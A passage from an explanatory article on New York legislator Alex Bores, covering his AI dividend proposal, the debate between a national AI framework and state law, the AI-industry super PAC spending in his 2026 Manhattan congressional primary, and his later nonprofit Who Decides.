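The plan gives no tax rates, thresholds or payment sizes, so nobody can calculate what a household would receive. It also does not specify whether every American would be paid, how the revenue would be split, or how the government would get the warrants. A rough calculation using figures from outside the plan suggests that the size of the payments would be the hardest problem. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on tokens, according to Fortune (2026).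 Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A 10% tax would raise that much only if companies spent about $32 trillion a year on tokens, roughly the size of the US economy. A "modest" token tax could pay for small checks, or for larger ones to far fewer people.

The triggers could also start payments for job losses that AI did not cause, because the share of people in work falls when the population ages or a recession begins. A token tax falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and a company that uses it to replace its clerks. Bores expects the warrants to pay off when workers most need the money, but competition between developers could lower AI prices so much that jobs disappear while the developers' shares stay below the warrant price.

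Bores responds to doubts about timing by arguing that the government has to arrange its stake early, because it would be much harder to bargain with a few companies that had already captured the wealth. This is a strong argument for the warrants, which would cost a company little unless it became enormously valuable, but a weaker one for the token tax, which Congress could pass later.

Some people in the industry favour similar ideas. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Bill Gates had called for taxes on AI tokens and robots, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said unemployment caused by AI could require new sources of tax revenue. In April, Bores had challenged AI companies to support his plan, saying that their talk of sharing the gains was otherwise "window dressing." To his left, Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed public ownership and governance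 of AI. Bores's dividend would give the public a share of the profits, but a warrant carries no vote in how a company is run. In its report on El-Sayed's proposal, The New Republic called Bores's New York law "comparatively weak."

### One national standard, or a national minimum

Bores has supported federal AI regulation since before he ran for Congress. In the 2025 podcast, he agreed that AI should be regulated at the federal level, then said, "Come back to me when it is." He was in a group text with legislators from about six states who were trying to keep their frontier-model bills similar. Also in 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws. Bores and Gounardes responded in a joint statement on the New York State Senate website: "This is not innovation; it's abdication." Congress removed the provision from the budget bill.

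Leading the Future, the super PAC network that spent against Bores, also says it wants a federal law. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes its call for "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework." Josh Vlasto, a strategist for the group, called the original RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American companies and help China win the race for AI leadership.

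Bores and Leading the Future both use the phrase "national framework," but they disagree about whether states should be able to pass stronger rules than the federal ones. When The New York Editorial Board asked Bores about this, he said they should "in most cases," depending on the specifics, which would make federal law mainly a minimum. Leading the Future wants a single standard in place of separate state rules, so federal law would also be a maximum.

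Bores wants states to keep experimenting with AI laws until Congress acts, and then wants Congress to adopt whatever worked. The White House framework instead asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). Axios expected Congress to struggle to pass such a law. If Congress overrode the states without passing strong rules of its own, companies would face fewer duties than they do now.

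Bores says that this is what Leading the Future really wants. "They are clearly liars," he told NBC News in February, and in May he argued that if the group sincerely wanted a national framework, it would support him, since he had proposed one. But the group could want a national law and still oppose his, because it dislikes the requirements or because he would let states add to them. Bores does have some reason for suspicion, since the group's public statements describe the aims of a federal law, such as creating jobs and protecting users, in much more detail than the duties it would accept for developers.

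Bores said in 2025 that for compliance "having 1 standard is way better," but his own position would let states go further than federal law in most cases, so companies might never get one standard. The RAISE Act shares California's definitions only because New York's legislators agreed to copy them.

A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 offers a possible compromise between the two sides. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to write and follow safety plans and report critical incidents to CAISI, which would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Unlike the final RAISE Act, the draft also protects AI whistleblowers. But New York would probably have to suspend much of the RAISE Act, and it could not tighten its rules on model development during those three years.

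## The 2026 congressional primary and the nonprofit that followed

Bores announced in October 2025 that he would run for the House seat Jerry Nadler was leaving. He said he was worried about what fast-advancing technology was doing to American democracy, and he pointed to Donald Trump's close ties with technology executives. His campaign raised $2.2 million by the end of the year, more than half of it on the first day, according to federal filings Axios cited. Most of the contributions he had received by February came from outside New York City, and 12% came from inside the district.

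Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side who had once worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson; and George Conway, the anti-Trump lawyer. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026).

### Leading the Future picks its first target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and planned to spend more than $100 million. The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* named its early backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. The organizers, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said they wanted "sensible guardrails" rather than deregulation, and chose New York as one of its first four states. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin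 McCune, wrote that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI," Fortune (2025) reported.

The group was copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Vlasto had advised one of those super PACs, Fairshake. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* noted that Congress, usually slow to regulate new technology, was by then fast-tracking a bill the crypto industry wanted. Legislators who see a colleague lose this way may stop pursuing regulation even if the industry spends nothing more.

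On November 17, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that criticizes large technology companies, congratulated Bores the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation. Bores likewise told Wired that month that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue.

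The ads came from Think Big, the affiliate Leading the Future uses in Democratic races. It spent nearly $120,000 on one ad in December and $326,000 on another in January, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Think Big opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act, but the January ad attacked him over immigration, which was much more damaging in a heavily Democratic district than writing an AI safety law. The ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by "building and selling the tech for ICE" and powering deportations.

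Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory, and also wrote to the television stations. The campaign complained that Think Big had bought the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. Vlasto called Bores a hypocrite and demanded that he disclose all his projects and pay at Palantir. The campaign repeated that Bores had never worked on the ICE contract, and said Palantir had used software from a 2018 patent in his name to read bank loan records for the Justice Department.

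The ad went beyond the public evidence, which did not show that Bores had built or sold anything for ICE. The hypocrisy charge was also awkward for Leading the Future because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big.

### The money, from December to June

Super PACs must report their spending to the FEC within 48 hours, or within 24 hours close to an election, so the public could follow it almost as it happened. Think Big had spent $1.2 million by February 13, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Six days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the Democratic arm of Public First Action, the nonprofit that favors AI regulation, was spending $450,000 on the other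 side, in support of Bores.

Public First's founder, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to see they could take up AI policy without fear that "the Death Star" would destroy them. His network had pledged $50 million for the midterms, half of what Leading the Future had promised, but outspent it in Manhattan.

The table shows the totals over the course of the campaign. The April figures come from City & State (2026). The early June figures come from the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which Transformer, a publication on AI and politics, compiles from FEC filings. The last pair comes from The Verge Today (2026), which also used Transformer's data.

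| 2026 | Spent against Bores by Think Big | Spent for Bores by AI-linked groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | $450,000 |
| April | $2.4 million | $1.2 million (one group only) |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Shortly before the vote | $8.2 million | $19.4 million |

Most of the money came near the end of the campaign. Think Big had spent more than $6.4 million by about June 8, according to one of its later reports, and its spending roughly doubled between the start of June and the vote. The groups supporting Bores spent nearly $14 million in less than three weeks.

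News reports gave very different totals for the race because they counted different things. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, spent about $13 million for Bores. Two smaller groups brought the spending for him to $19.4 million, although Politico counted about $18 million. The total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also includes Think Big's $8.2 million. All advertising in the race came to about $26 million, less than the AI-linked spending alone, probably because independent expenditures also include mailers and other costs. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) put all outside money at more than $40 million, including Michael Bloomberg's spending for Lasher.

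By April, former mayor Bloomberg had put $4.3 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, which eventually spent about $10 million. That was more than Think Big spent attacking Bores, but much less than the outside money backing Bores.

### How the AI companies were connected

Rogelberg's headline describes a war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had links to the groups, but neither paid for the ads directly.

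Think Big, which opposes Bores, had raised $25 million by mid-October, nearly all of it from Leading the Future. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists one other top donor, Ron Conway, who gave $500,000. Think Big is linked to OpenAI through Brockman, the company's president, though an OpenAI employee has denied that it represents the company. Brockman's political spending is distinct from OpenAI's, but it will inevitably affect how people see the company. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs policy ads and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

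Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is aligned with Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic has said that the money could not go to federal election activity, so if Public First kept to that condition, other donors must have paid for the PAC's ads. By June 30, Public First had raised more than $80 million and Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first donation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The restriction is weaker than it sounds because a donation that pays an organization's salaries and lobbying costs leaves it free to raise money from others for elections.

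Dream NYC, one of the smaller groups supporting Bores, had a more direct link to Anthropic's staff. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave it $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 it had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer. Dylan Mavrides, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, gave another $100,000. The other group, You Can Push Back, belonged to Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, who pledged $3.5 million to counter the attack ads.

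Employees of AI companies also gave to Bores directly. By early June, Anthropic staff had given $186,000 in 56 contributions and Google staff $73,800. OpenAI staff gave $57,500, although the company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

Some of Bores's allies disliked having one set of technology donors fight another on his behalf. In the last week, a new super PAC called Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on two videos for him. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party. The group had raised $5 million, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026). It could not match the industry's spending, so it used its ads to tell voters where that money was going.

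### The result on June 23

Lasher won 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, with 98% of scanners reporting, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. Schlossberg took 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Bores told his supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. A week earlier, Bores (2026) had called their spending "a credential" and said he welcomed it.

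After Bores lost, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, took this restraint as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. He argued that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

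### Did the attacks backfire?

The polls give Calvin's argument some support. A March poll for Bores's own campaign had Schlossberg at 22%, Bores at 19%, Lasher at 14% and Conway at 10%, so the first ads hadn't stopped Bores from becoming a serious contender. By then, AI-linked groups had spent more against him than for him. If he really had started in single digits, his support had at least doubled.

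But a little-known candidate with $2.2 million would normally gain support over five months of campaigning, even without the attacks. Bores had raised his first $1.2 million before Leading the Future named him, so the attacks can't explain his early fundraising. Campaigns also tend to publish the polls that show them doing well.

Between the March poll and the primary, Lasher's share rose by 25 points and Bores's by 16, while Schlossberg's halved. Both AI camps spent most of their money during that period. If the ads caused a large backlash in Bores's favor, it was smaller than whatever was helping Lasher.

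Lasher had several advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and Bloomberg paid for his advertising. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) reported that NY-12 is the most heavily Jewish district in the country and that the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus of the race. In Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*, a Lasher volunteer described him as knowledgeable, realistic and likely to be effective.

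The winner had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a data center moratorium. Voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either of the top two candidates, so the result is poor evidence of what Manhattan Democrats think about AI. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, but the nomination went to another supporter of the act.

AI-linked groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, which makes the attacks' effect on voters even harder to measure. Nobody can separate voters who resented the attack ads from voters who liked the positive ones. He lost by four points, so the attacks could have cost him the seat, but he might also have finished a distant third if Leading the Future had ignored him.

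There is better evidence that the attacks backfired with donors. Larsen and Guardrails Alliance both entered the race to offset them, and Public First's organizers told Axios that anger at such attacks had helped them raise $20 million in ten days around the primary. The quality of the ads may have contributed. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by a supporter, mocked the group behind the ads for accusing Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, of secretly working for the AI industry, and for mailing Upper East Side voters internet jargon such as "doomer." The account is partisan, but the message it describes would have puzzled many voters.

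Public First spent heavily on the race and lost. By Rogelberg's figures, groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on all 2026 elections by late June, about two-thirds of it on Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the groups had wanted to be able to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion."

Kovacevich also said that both networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. Leading the Future did badly by that measure. Lasher kept his positions on AI after watching the campaign against Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his race for the state Senate that same week after criticizing AI super PAC money. Neither case rules out that other politicians were deterred, since a politician who quietly decides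 not to sponsor a bill leaves no record.

Think Big seems to have treated the race as an exception. By December 1, it had spent $18.8 million on elections, 43% of it against Bores, the only candidate on Transformer's list that it opposed. It spent the rest supporting candidates, with no more than $1.4 million on any one of them.

### Who Decides

On September 15, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to help Democratic-leaning groups agree on AI policy before the 2028 presidential election. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It is unclear who gave the first $10 million, and nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors. Knowing who they are would help people judge the group's independence, since employees of AI companies had helped finance both Bores's campaign and one of the super PACs that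 supported it.

Bores told Gioino that he could not outspend Leading the Future. He plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there, helping them develop their own AI agendas and agree on "a shared floor" of policies. His model is the coalition of 55 organizations that supported the RAISE Act, whose members' interests ranged from AI policy to chatbots in schools. He thinks there is little time, because most voters have settled views on Medicare but are still working out which questions to ask about AI.

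Bores said seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, shortly before the launch. All of them were Democrats, though Bores said he would talk to anyone.

A poll of 1,502 registered voters for the new group was less encouraging about how much voters care about AI. It came last of 13 issues, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast. Majorities of both parties' voters wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. That was a fairly easy choice, because few people would prefer to leave a decision to billionaires. The question also didn't cover how the public should decide or what it should give up to do so.

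The low ranking is more informative because it was inconvenient for the group that paid for the poll. It also agrees with an earlier survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in that survey, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Bores says that 80% of Americans want more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. Most voters seem to agree with Bores about AI but not to choose candidates because of it, which was a problem for a campaign so closely identified with the issue.

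The November midterms showed that AI can matter to voters as a local issue. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 jurisdictions with ballot measures on data centers voted against unchecked development. Democrats won control of Congress but had no agreed AI policy, and one party insider told Irwin, "There is no plan." Progressives wanted moratoriums and protections for workers, business-friendly members preferred milder versions, and others wanted to start with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have.

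Who Decides aims to fix this, but a set of policies that all these groups would accept would probably look more like the final RAISE Act than the independent testing and AI dividend Bores ran on. He might make much the same compromise with his own party that he made with Hochul.

Lasher won the general election on November 3 (Campbell, 2026, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*) and takes office in January 2027. Bores's current Assembly term ends on December 31, the day before the RAISE Act's main duties begin.
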